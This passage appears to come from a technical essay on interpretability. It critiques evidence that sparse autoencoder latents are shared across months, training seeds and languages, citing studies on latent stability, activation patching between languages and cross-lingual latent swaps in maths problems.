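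Dalili and Mahdavi report that moving a month's activation around the ring changes the model's calendar predictions. This intervention is the most relevant because it changes the month while keeping the activation in the plane. Their most detailed measurements come from a different experiment, with prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the component in the weekday group's subspace from the activation at the first "Monday" lowered the total probability of all seven weekday names as the next word from 90.0% to 45.2%. The corresponding experiment with months lowered the total probability of the month names from 86.1% to 40.9%.

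They also replaced the month with an unrelated noun and added the group's average vector for months. At double strength, this raised the probability of a month from 5.6% to 78.7%, while a random vector of the same length raised it only to 5.9%.

These results show that the group affects whether the model predicts a month, but they don't show that the ring determines which month. Twelve evenly spaced points on a ring average to zero, so the average vector mostly contains what the months have in common outside the ring. A total over all twelve names also would not change if the model switched its prediction from January to July.

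### Training the dictionary again

If the model determines the plane and the dictionary determines how it is split among latents, retraining the dictionary should change the split but not the plane. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many latents reappear when only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights, changes. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

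In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with only 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so not all of them were noise. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

This seems to conflict with the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute the high figures in earlier work to smaller dictionaries and a different design. In their own tests, SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

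Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in the other runs. The average was about 75%, partly because they required only the decoder directions to match. Roughly half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8% to 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell to about 8% and then levelled off.

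Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions of variation among the unstable latents in one run and used them to approximate the unstable latents of another. This worked nearly as well as using the other run's own directions. They conclude that runs with different seeds often learn different directions within the same subspace.

A toy model supports this explanation. It has 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 that all lie in one plane. Across SAEs trained from several seeds, latents for the unrestricted features reappeared almost every time, while those for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The plane itself was still more similar across runs than chance would predict.

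This affects claims about two inputs. Suppose one run's latents point at January, April, July and October on the ring, and another run's are rotated by 45 degrees, so that one points halfway between February and March.

| Pair | Overlap score, run 1 | Overlap score, run 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, February | 1/2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| February, March | 1 | 1/3 | 0.87 |
| January, July | 0 | 0 | −1 |

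Both runs reconstruct every month exactly, but a different neighbouring pair has more in common in each. Every latent has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart in the other run, so all of them count as having reappeared by the usual threshold.

### Do matched latents do the same thing?

Two latents can point in the same direction but fire on different inputs, so ablating them can have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the results may not transfer to language models. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and matched every sampled latent with one in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li ablated each latent separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the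 squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the change from ablating the sampled latent.

The results varied widely:

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 304 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 1,057 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 70% | 2,016 | 1,790 |

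The passes are not due to chance, because no pair passed when Li matched latents with those of an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. But even among pairs with both cosines above 0.7, between 11% and 41% failed.

Li's formula for the same error, measured at the edited layer, explains why 0.7 is too lenient. The error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

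where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two latents' activations across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $c = 0.7$, the error is at least 0.51 even when the two latents fire in perfect proportion. A pair can only get below 0.25 at this layer if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. The error at the edited layer predicted the outcome at the output for about 99% of pairs. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found is therefore probably an overestimate of how many latents have an interchangeable counterpart.

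Li also tried replacing a latent with several latents from the other SAE. This rarely worked where a single match had failed, though one might expect it to if the two SAEs divide the same subspace differently. Even with a fitted weight for every latent in the other SAE, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs passed in any setting.

This counts against the simplest version of the subspace explanation, but two dictionaries can fail the test even if they cover the same plane. In the two rotated runs above, the best weighted sum of the second run's latents reproduces the January latent's contributions over the twelve months with an error of 0.44. The latents that replace it activate on April, where the January latent is inactive. Removing the whole plane, by contrast, would have the same effect whichever run it came from. Li's experiment removed the contributions of latents rather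 than whole subspaces, so it doesn't show whether removing subspaces would have more reproducible effects.

### How large a subspace?

The best argument for describing the months' common representation as a subspace is that the description doesn't depend on how a dictionary splits that subspace among latents. The danger is that a large enough subspace contains part of almost any activation. In the extreme case, the subspace is the entire activation space, which every input uses.

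Suppose a researcher says that an input uses a subspace if at least 10% of its activation's squared length lies there. If we treat two unrelated activations as random vectors, a random subspace of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space gives the results below.

| Dimensions of the subspace | Average share of squared length | Chance that both inputs "use" it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | practically zero |
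| 8 | 1% | practically zero |
| 77 | 10% | about 24% |
| 154 | 20% | over 99% |
| 450 | 59% | practically certain |

The last row is relevant to the unstable latents in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the subspaces of these latents as lower-rank, and they are smaller than those of the stable latents. But their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, is still 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. We therefore learn almost nothing from finding that two sentences both have a component in such a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues report a random baseline for the toy model but not for GPT-2, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement between runs depends on the subspaces' size alone. The agreement is probably not all chance, because a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run worked almost equally well on another.

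Two vectors are fairly likely to look similar when projected onto a small subspace such as a plane. For two random vectors, the cosine between their projections onto a plane exceeds 0.87 one time in six. The closeness of January and February in the plane is therefore weak evidence if no other pair is tested. The whole ring of months is much stronger evidence, because twelve points can be ordered around a circle in about 20 million ways (counting rotations and reflections as the same).

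That argument fails if the researcher uses the calendar to find the plane. For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a linear map from one group's six coordinates to evenly spaced points in calendar order. Twelve random points with six coordinates would explain about 55% of the variation in those targets by chance, and with eleven coordinates they would fit perfectly. The ring in Mistral is better evidence because the method that produced the plot did not use the order of the months.

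We can't infer the feature's dimension from the width of a group either. In tests on artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi penalised groups for using more dimensions than they needed, but groups matched to one-dimensional features still had an average effective rank of 4.2. One way to justify two dimensions for the months is to fit the plane on ten months and check that the other two fall in the right places. A third dimension is worth adding only if it improves the prediction for months left out of the fit, or the effect of an intervention.

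### Testing the plane across seeds and by intervention

Researchers who claim that two months share latents should report results from several seeds, including the range of overlap scores. If the claim is about a plane, they should estimate the plane separately from each dictionary and measure the angles between the estimates. If the estimates differ as much as random planes do, the shared subspace may be a product of one training run.

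Random subspaces of the same dimension show how much two unrelated inputs would appear to share, but they are a weak control for ablation. Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random eight-dimensional subspace contains about 0.2% of an activation's squared length, and removing it would change very little regardless of what the real subspace does. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore also subtracted a random vector of the same length as the component they had removed, and the probability of a month stayed at 86.2%. As a stricter control, they removed the subspace of the group that was second best at detecting months. That group also responds to months, but the probability was still 85.9%.

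Interventions should act on the plane, not only on one latent. In the four-latent dictionary, February is 0.87 of the January latent plus 0.5 of the April latent. Setting the January latent to zero therefore leaves a weaker vector pointing at April instead of removing the month.

A better test is an interchange intervention on the whole plane. Suppose a prompt asks which month comes after January, and we replace January's component in the plane with July's. If later layers read both months from this plane, the answer should change from February to August. Using April's component instead should change it to May, and so on around the ring. The same swaps in a random plane should leave the answer at February. The plane should also come from different prompts than the ones in the test.

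## Translated texts: sharing in some layers and not others

The comparisons so far have mostly used a single layer, which isn't enough for translations. An English sentence and its Chinese translation usually have no tokens in common, so their activations must differ in the earliest layers. If the model has to continue each text in its own language, they must also differ near the output. Any common representation has to lie in between, and anyone who claims that the model represents the two sentences alike should specify the layers.

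### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found a similar circuit each time. Latents for smallness and for antonyms activate latents that promote words for "large". A separate group of latents tracks the language of the prompt and determines which word for "large" the model outputs.

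The researchers sorted 27 latents into groups they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned attribution graphs. An attribution graph maps how latents influence one another and the output on one prompt, and pruning removes latents with little influence. So the three prompts share more latents on the same-unit reading than they do if we count only latents that influence the answer enough to survive pruning.

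The drop from 20 to 10 could come from pruning even if the languages use the same machinery. Pruning applies a cut-off to a graded quantity, and a latent has to clear it in all three graphs. If each of the 20 had an independent 79% chance of surviving in each graph, only about half would survive in all three. The figure of 20 out of 27 doesn't measure how much the prompts overlap, because the researchers chose the 27 partly for firing on many languages. Some of them might also fire on an unrelated question in all three languages.

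They then changed one part of the circuit at a time. An English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" activates synonym latents at about the same depth as the antonym latents. When the researchers suppressed the antonym latents and activated the synonym latents, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the size latents on "small", "petit" or "小" with temperature latents from an English prompt about "hot", Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the early latents that identify the language, the language of the answer changed but its meaning did not.

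The synonym swap required unnaturally strong activations. The researchers set the synonym latents to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, and the swap only began to work at about four times. This scaling also makes each latent's interference along other directions six times as large. Still, interference alone would be unlikely to produce a suitable synonym in three languages, and the swap began to work at a similar strength in each. The geometry of the synonym and antonym latents also doesn't reflect their effects. They have opposite functions, yet every synonym latent's encoder vector has a positive inner product with every antonym latent's.

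The replacement latents for meaning came from English prompts. They evidently work in French and Chinese runs, but French latents might not work as well in an English run. Lindsey and colleagues found that the multilingual latents for "large" often act more strongly on the English word than on words in other languages, which seem to depend more on additional language-specific latents. They describe English as the default output of an otherwise multilingual representation.

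### An overlap score for each layer

To see how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every latent that fired anywhere in each text. They then computed the overlap score for each paragraph, at each layer and for each pair of languages. Their baseline was the same score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

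The latents in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers overlapped much more between translations. This overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems. Anthropic summarises this as shared circuitry increasing with scale, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The score is hard to interpret without the baseline. Suppose a paragraph and its translation each activate 100 latents in some layer. If they share 30, the score is 30/170, or 0.18. If unrelated paragraphs share 15, they score 15/185, or 0.08. The translations score more than twice as high as the unrelated paragraphs, but we would expect half of their overlap from any two paragraphs.

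A change in the score between layers is also ambiguous. Suppose a paragraph and its translation share 30 latents in a middle layer and each has 20 others, for a score of 30/70, or 0.43. If they still share 30 in a late layer but each has 120 others, the score falls to 30/270, or 0.11. Low scores in the first and last layers may therefore reflect more language-specific latents, fewer shared ones, or both. Reporting the number of shared latents and the number active in each text would distinguish these possibilities.

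The score doesn't account for how strongly, where or how often a latent fires. An English paragraph about a dog chasing a cat and a French one about a cat chasing a dog might activate the same latents for dogs, cats and chasing.

### Why longer texts score higher

A latent only has to fire once in a text to count, so unrelated texts can overlap more simply because they are longer. Suppose each latent has probability $p$ of firing at any token, regardless of what the text is about. The probability that it fires at least once in $T$ tokens is $q = 1 - (1-p)^T$, and the expected overlap score of two unrelated texts is about $q/(2-q)$. With $p = 0.001$, the score is 0.01 for texts of 20 tokens, 0.10 for 200 tokens and 0.46 for 1,000. Real latents depend heavily on content and differ in how often they fire, but greater length would still tend to raise their overlap scores.

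Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that the score for translations does rise with length. They considered two explanations:

1. The score mostly reflects activations that have nothing to do with meaning, such as weak spurious ones or latents for position in the text.
2. The model builds up a fuller representation as it reads, and this representation is more alike across languages.

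To decide between the two explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with each other, and did the same for the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first sentences on average, so they expected equal scores if the first explanation was right. But the last sentences usually scored higher. Among unrelated paragraphs, first sentences overlapped more than last sentences. Jermyn and Gurnee take both results as evidence for the second explanation.

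The test rules out accumulation within a sentence as the reason last sentences score higher, because their length is about the same. Latents for late positions can't easily explain it either, since they would also raise the score for unrelated last sentences, which was lower. The gap between translations and unrelated texts therefore grows over a paragraph.

Carrying the paragraph's topic forward would produce both results, even if the model didn't understand the last sentence any better. By then, the model has read the same paragraph in both runs, in different languages, and latents for its topic may still be active. Unrelated paragraphs have different topics, so their last sentences would have less in common than their first, where the model has little context and may activate more generic latents. Carrying a topic forward is a kind of build-up, but a much weaker one than representing each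 sentence more fully.

The test compares equally long sentences, so it also leaves open how much of the original rise comes from accumulation when lengths differ. The two explanations could both be correct. It would help to measure the same pair of sentences alone, after their own paragraphs, and after unrelated paragraphs. If the score rises only after their own paragraphs, the relevant context matters. If it rises equally after unrelated ones, something about late positions matters. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

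### Two scripts for one language

Recording latents only at the last token of a sentence avoids accumulation. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, did this for 300 sentences in every layer of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one to the other, so changing the script doesn't change the words or their meaning.

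| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

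The last two rows isolate meaning. Karne matched unrelated sentences to the originals in length to within three words. At about 22 active latents per sentence, the figure for one middle layer, a score of 0.39 corresponds to about 13 shared latents and 0.13 to about 5. The overlap for meaning peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. Most of the sentences probably end in a full stop, so the last token may often be the same in both languages, but that would be equally true of the unrelated pairs.

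The Cyrillic version of a Serbian sentence takes about 15% more tokens than the Latin version, but the difference in token count accounts for only about 3% of the variance in overlap.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They selected neurons and latents that fire mainly on particular languages, then converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages to Latin letters and repeated the selection. The two selections typically had an overlap score below 0.3, and the units selected for romanised text had almost none in common with those for English. The overlap was low in every layer for latents, and for neurons it rose to only about 0.3, near the middle of a small Llama model.

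The two studies measure different things. A sentence might activate 100 latents, 10 of which indicate its language and script. If changing the script replaces only those 10, the overlap score is 90/110, or 0.82, over all latents and 0 over the language latents. Verma and colleagues' result concerns the second kind of score, so it is compatible with many shared latents for meaning. The near-zero overlap with English also follows partly from selecting units that prefer one language. Romanised Hindi or Chinese may also be rarer in training data than Serbian in either of its scripts, so the conversion would change how familiar the text is to the model as well as its letters.

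They also shuffled the words within each sentence and repeated the selection. The overlap with the original selection often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, so these units evidently depend less on word order than on the characters or tokens themselves. In another experiment, they took the neurons selected for Hindi only when it was written in its native script and replaced their activations with their averages on English text. The model then switched to fluent English. These neurons therefore affect the output language, and a study that omitted them would miss a real difference between the runs.

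Script also affects latents for meaning, especially in later layers. Karne selected latents that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels describe content, then checked whether they fire on the Serbian versions. At layer 16, they failed to fire in 20.8% of cases in Latin letters and 21.3% in Cyrillic. At layer 53, the rates were 25.6% and 34.6%. Some of these failures may come from the dictionary. Karne suggests that a related, more general latent may fire instead, and with absorption a more specific one could. In either case, the activation could still contain the content.

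### Grammar in one middle layer

Two inputs can share many latents without any of them affecting what the model does. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) started instead from latents that influence a particular judgement. They trained a linear probe for each combination of 23 languages and concepts such as number, gender and tense, on layer 16 of both Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They then found the 32 latents that most influenced each probe's decision.

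For the same concept in different languages, these sets had overlap scores of up to 50%, which means about 21 of the 32 latents were the same. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. As a partial baseline, the researchers compared the multilingual latents for different grammatical values, such as masculine gender and past tense, and found an average overlap of 13.9%. But masculine gender and singular number had 40.6% in common. Languages often mark both with a single word form, as in French "il", so a latent that seems to represent gender across languages may partly represent number.

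Removing every latent that was influential in at least two languages reduced the accuracy of the Llama probes to 61% on average. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these latents reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop. These results show which latents the probes rely on, but the probes are not part of the model and could rely on a shared latent that Llama never uses.

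Brinkmann and colleagues changed one latent at a time while the model was translating. Changing a latent for tense, gender or number often changed that property of the translation without affecting the others. This is direct evidence that some shared latents influence output in several languages. But the researchers chose the latents by hand, usually had to set them to values outside their normal range, and had to tune those values for each concept and language. Some changes failed or produced nonsense. Some latents with a strong effect on a probe also had little effect on what the model wrote.

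The results come from only one layer, so they don't show where the common representation begins or ends. A middle layer seemed a reasonable choice, but if the relevant depth differs between languages or concepts, measuring one layer will underestimate the overlap for some of them.

### Models trained with more or less English

The middle layers might match only because the model converts everything into something like English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the training text. They also trained one model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

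For each latent of their cross-layer transcoders, they calculated the proportion $p_l$ of its active sequences in each language $l$, and then the normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l.$$

The score is 0 for a latent that fires in only one language, 0.43 for one that fires equally in two, and 1 for one that fires equally in all five. In the 12-layer models, the average score (weighted by how often each latent fires) was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A common middle stage therefore doesn't require English, although a model trained mostly on English may still be biased towards English.

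This score describes latents, not pairs of texts. A latent that fires on commas in all five languages would score 1, but that wouldn't show that the model represents a sentence and its translation alike. The attribution graphs are more specific. For example, Harrasse and colleagues gave the models lists of seasons to complete in several languages and found multilingual groups of latents in the middle layers and mostly language-specific ones in the layers before and after.

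The four-layer models had similar scores in every layer. Even in the larger models, the boundaries varied. When the tokenizer kept words intact, the first layer sometimes linked words with the same meaning across languages. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and much of the processing up to layer 3 went into reassembling them.

### Copying states from one language to another

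None of these studies tests whether the states of two languages are interchangeable at each layer. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, come closer to doing so. They found sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as from Hindi to English and from Kashmiri to English. They then copied the residual stream at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

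A translation could improve after this either because the donor run supplied the sentence's meaning or because it supplied only an instruction such as "write English". To tell which, Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiment with a donor run on a different sentence, with the average state of all the good runs, and with a shift along the average difference between good and bad runs, since only a donor run on the matching sentence contains that sentence's content.

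| What becomes available | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English as the default | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| The final target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Gemma, copying the state from a donor run that translates into English made little difference before layer 15. Qian and Scherrer scored the output's similarity to the correct English translation on a 100-point scale, with and without the copied state. Copying improved the score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 points at layer 16. The improvements were 7.8 and 28.5 points when the donor run used a different sentence, so the copied state supplied the language but no detectable content.

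Content appeared one layer later. When both runs translated into the same language, the matching donor's advantage over the unrelated one grew from 0.4 points at layer 16 to 4.4 at layer 17. On a four-choice reading test, copying the state from a language in which the model answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Unrelated donors reached only about 26%, close to chance.

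The reading test shows a larger effect than translation but is weaker evidence of shared content. The correct option has the same letter in both languages, so the copied state might carry only "B". A donor run with the same passage but reordered options would test this. If the state carried the content of the answer, the model should choose the letter for that content in its own prompt, not the donor's letter. Translation requires the model to produce a whole sentence, so the smaller effect there is better evidence that some content transfers.

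These onsets also apply to only the last token position. The model may have processed the content earlier at the positions of the sentence's own words, and attention may then have moved it to the last position around layer 17, as it moves first-letter information in the spelling task. Qian and Scherrer say their results show what is available in the state at that position, not where the model computes it.

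Their results with sparse autoencoders are a reason not to rely on latents alone. Copying the full state or an average state switched 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs to English, but using the sparse latents they identified for the same change switched only 0% to 5%. The reverse happened with closely related target languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. Fifty latents captured over 90% of the average difference between the two at layers 24 and 25, but copying even the full state at the position tested changed the output language in only 6% to 7% of cases.

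### What "shared in layers 10 to 20" can mean

Suppose an English sentence and its Swahili translation have a high overlap score in layers 10 to 20 and a low one elsewhere. The usual interpretation is that the early layers convert each language into a common form, the middle layers work on it, and the late layers express the result in the right language. This predicts that replacing the content in the middle layers should change what the model says in either language, while replacing the language signal should change only the language it uses.

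Several results fit this interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues changed operation, operand and language separately. Harrasse and colleagues set one language's late latents to zero and activated those of another. The word in the second language then rose substantially in the model's ranking, though reaching the top usually took further changes. Qian and Scherrer found that the final target language is settled several layers after content becomes available. However, the process is not strictly sequential, because the English default came first in their experiments, and the latents that identify language in Haiku are active from the early layers.

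Later layers might also not use the match. What one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it. If layer 10 adds the same vector for both sentences and no layer through layer 20 removes it, the sentences will share that vector at all eleven layers, even if no layer uses it. A match in eleven consecutive layers is therefore not eleven independent pieces of evidence. The probe latents with little effect on Llama's writing may be an example of content that is present but mostly unused.

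The runs may instead reach the same content at different depths. Suppose the model has worked out the English sentence by layer 8 and keeps its content until layer 20. Swahili words break into more tokens, so the model takes until layer 14 to work out the translation, and keeps its content until layer 26. A same-layer comparison finds a match only in layers 14 to 20, although each run holds the content for 13 layers. If the English run had lost the content after layer 12, the comparison would find no match in any layer.

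This example is invented, but such delays are plausible. The tokenizer of Gemma-3-27B uses about 1.2 tokens per word for English and 2.3 for Serbian in Cyrillic, and a 12-layer model used its first layers to process fragmented Arabic words. Differences in speed between languages could make a model look less multilingual than it is, especially for languages rare in its training data.

### Testing a match that holds in some layers

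Researchers should report the score in every layer, next to the scores of baseline pairs and the number of active latents on each side. Reporting only the highest-scoring layer makes any two texts look more alike, including unrelated ones. Researchers should also report how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations for each language at each layer, since it may represent some languages badly. Qian and Scherrer could not test whether latents control the switch to English in Llama because the dictionaries reconstructed its activations too poorly.

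The baseline should match the test pair in length, script and topic. Karne matched length in words, which leaves the token counts different between languages. This matters little when the score uses only the last token, but when it covers whole texts, each unrelated text should have as many tokens as the text it replaces. The baseline texts should also differ in script in the same way as the test texts. Karne's baseline for Serbian in two scripts was a Serbian sentence and an unrelated Russian one, both in Cyrillic. Two unrelated Serbian sentences, one in each script, would be a closer match.

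A separate baseline is needed to control for topic. If an English football report overlaps with its French translation no more than with another French football report, the shared latents represent football and not the particular match. The unrelated paragraphs in the Haiku study covered diverse topics, so that baseline can't distinguish a shared topic from shared content. A baseline that compares two different reports of the same length on the same subject would make that distinction.

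Comparing different depths is harder because each layer usually has its own dictionary, so latent 500 at layer 8 is unrelated to latent 500 at layer 14. A cross-layer transcoder doesn't solve this, since each of its latents reads from only one layer. RSA and CKA can compare any two layers over a set of sentences, but their scores also depend on how each layer arranges its features in superposition. One can also fit a linear map from layer 8 to layer 14 on English text, apply it to new English sentences, and compare the results with the layer 14 activations for their Swahili translations. A model with 34 layers has 1,156 combinations of an English layer and a Swahili layer, so a search for the best match must also be run on the baseline pairs.

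Researchers should then test the layers where the match appears with an intervention. They can copy the state from the translation, from an unrelated sentence in the same language, and from an average over many sentences in that language. If only the translation preserves the content of the answer, the match matters at that layer. If all three do, the later layers don't use the copied state for content. Researchers can also swap only the latents that coincide, as a study of maths problems in six languages does.

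Copying can also show at which layer a model reaches usable content in each language. The researcher can copy English donors, and then Swahili donors, into the same third-language run at every layer, and record the first layer where the matching sentence has an advantage over an unrelated one. If that layer is 8 with English donors and 14 with Swahili donors, the model reaches usable content later in Swahili.

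## Maths problems in six languages: swapping the latents that coincide

If a model uses the same latents to solve a maths problem in English and in German, copying their values from one run into the other should have little effect on the output. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on five small open models. They also trained a second SAE at each layer to make the latents for solutions of the same problem more similar, but this often didn't make the latents more interchangeable.

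### Six solutions to each problem

The problems came from a set of 250 grade-school maths problems translated into many languages. Each model wrote step-by-step solutions in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 (Llama-3.2-3B) and 202 (Qwen3-4B).

The solutions are not translations of one another, so they differ in length and wording. The researchers aligned them by counting back up to 500 tokens from the end of each solution. The last few tokens probably correspond well, but the 200th token from the end of a Chinese solution may belong to a different step than the 200th from the end of the German one.

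At each layer they trained an ordinary SAE that keeps the 128 largest latents, and a second one with an extra term in its loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The sum runs over the $N$ activations in a training batch. $P_i$ contains the other activations from solutions of the same problem, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the latents of activations $i$ and $j$, divided by 0.1. This division makes a pair with a cosine of 0.9 count about 148 times as much as one with 0.4. The loss is low when the activations most similar to $i$ come from the same problem, in any language and at any position. A latent that fired throughout every solution about jewels would lower the loss, even if it had nothing to do with the arithmetic.

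### The swap

For each pair of languages and each position, the procedure is:

1. Record the residual-stream vector $r_{\text{tgt}}$ from the target solution and $r_{\text{src}}$ from the donor solution.
2. Encode both with the SAE to get their latents, $f_{\text{tgt}}$ and $f_{\text{src}}$.
3. Find the set $S$ of latents that are active in both.
4. Copy the donor's values for the latents in $S$ into $f_{\text{tgt}}$, and leave the other latents alone.
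5. Decode the result and add the target's reconstruction error, $r_{\text{tgt}} - \text{decode}(f_{\text{tgt}})$.
6. Put this vector into the target's run and compare the next-token probabilities at the end of the solution with those from the undisturbed run.

Without step 5, the swap would also delete everything in the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which could change the output by itself. The latents outside $S$ cancel, so steps 4 and 5 amount to

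$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{tgt}} + \sum_{j \in S} (f_{\text{src},j} - f_{\text{tgt},j})\, d_j.$$

The activation changes only by the difference between the two solutions' values for the shared latents.

To measure disruption, Bogdanov and Huang use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It is 0 if nothing changes. With only two possible tokens, a fall from 90% to 62% for the likelier one gives about 0.2, and a fall from 90% to 12% gives about 1.6. They then divide by the number of shared latents:

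$$\text{disruption per shared latent} = \frac{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{cross}} - \overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{same}}}{\overline{|S|}}.$$

Subtracting $\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{same}}$ is meant to remove any disruption that also occurs within one language, but the same-language swap copies a solution's latents into that same solution, so this term is zero by construction. Swapping between two differently worded German solutions would be more useful because it would show how much disruption comes from wording alone, but the study sampled only one solution per problem and language.

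### More similar but not more interchangeable

The shared fraction in this table is the ordinary SAE's number of shared latents divided by 128. The last column counts the layers where the second SAE had less disruption per shared latent than the ordinary one.

| Model | Shared fraction | Average gain in CKA from similarity training | Layers with less disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
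| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

In the two Qwen models the shared fraction rises with depth, from 11–15% to 50–62%. Llama stays at 4–6% throughout, although the researchers had picked the range of layers where its CKA between languages was highest. (The overlap score is lower than the shared fraction. For two inputs that share 90% of their 128 active latents, it is 0.82.)

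Training for similarity raised CKA almost everywhere, and most in Llama. But Llama did not improve more than Qwen, and Gemma did not improve anywhere, which suggests that CKA is not a good guide to interchangeability.

Bogdanov and Huang suggest that the training helps when a model already shares a moderate number of latents. It reduced disruption in 20 of the 24 layers with a shared fraction between 15% and 60%, but in only 1 of the 17 layers above that range and 18 of the 37 below it. A simpler explanation may be that the training works in Qwen. Every Qwen layer improved, whatever its shared fraction, with 20 in the middle group, one in the top group and four in the bottom group. The four failures in the middle group are all Phi layers. Because all the middle group's successes come from Qwen, we can't tell whether moderate sharing matters.

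SAE representations of two inputs can become more similar without becoming interchangeable, because the training changes only the dictionary and not the model's activations. An encoder can make a German and an English solution look more alike by discarding whatever differs between them, but the SAE then reconstructs the activations less well. The second SAE's reconstruction error was typically 1.5 to 2 times the ordinary SAE's.

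This also makes the swap test easier to pass. Anything the encoder doesn't capture ends up in the reconstruction error, and step 5 leaves that part of the activation in place. If a dictionary missed everything the model uses, swapping its latents would cause no disruption. This may explain some of Qwen's improvement. At layers 16 and 19 of the smaller Qwen model, the reconstruction error more than tripled, and these two layers had the largest falls in disruption, about 14-fold and 13-fold.

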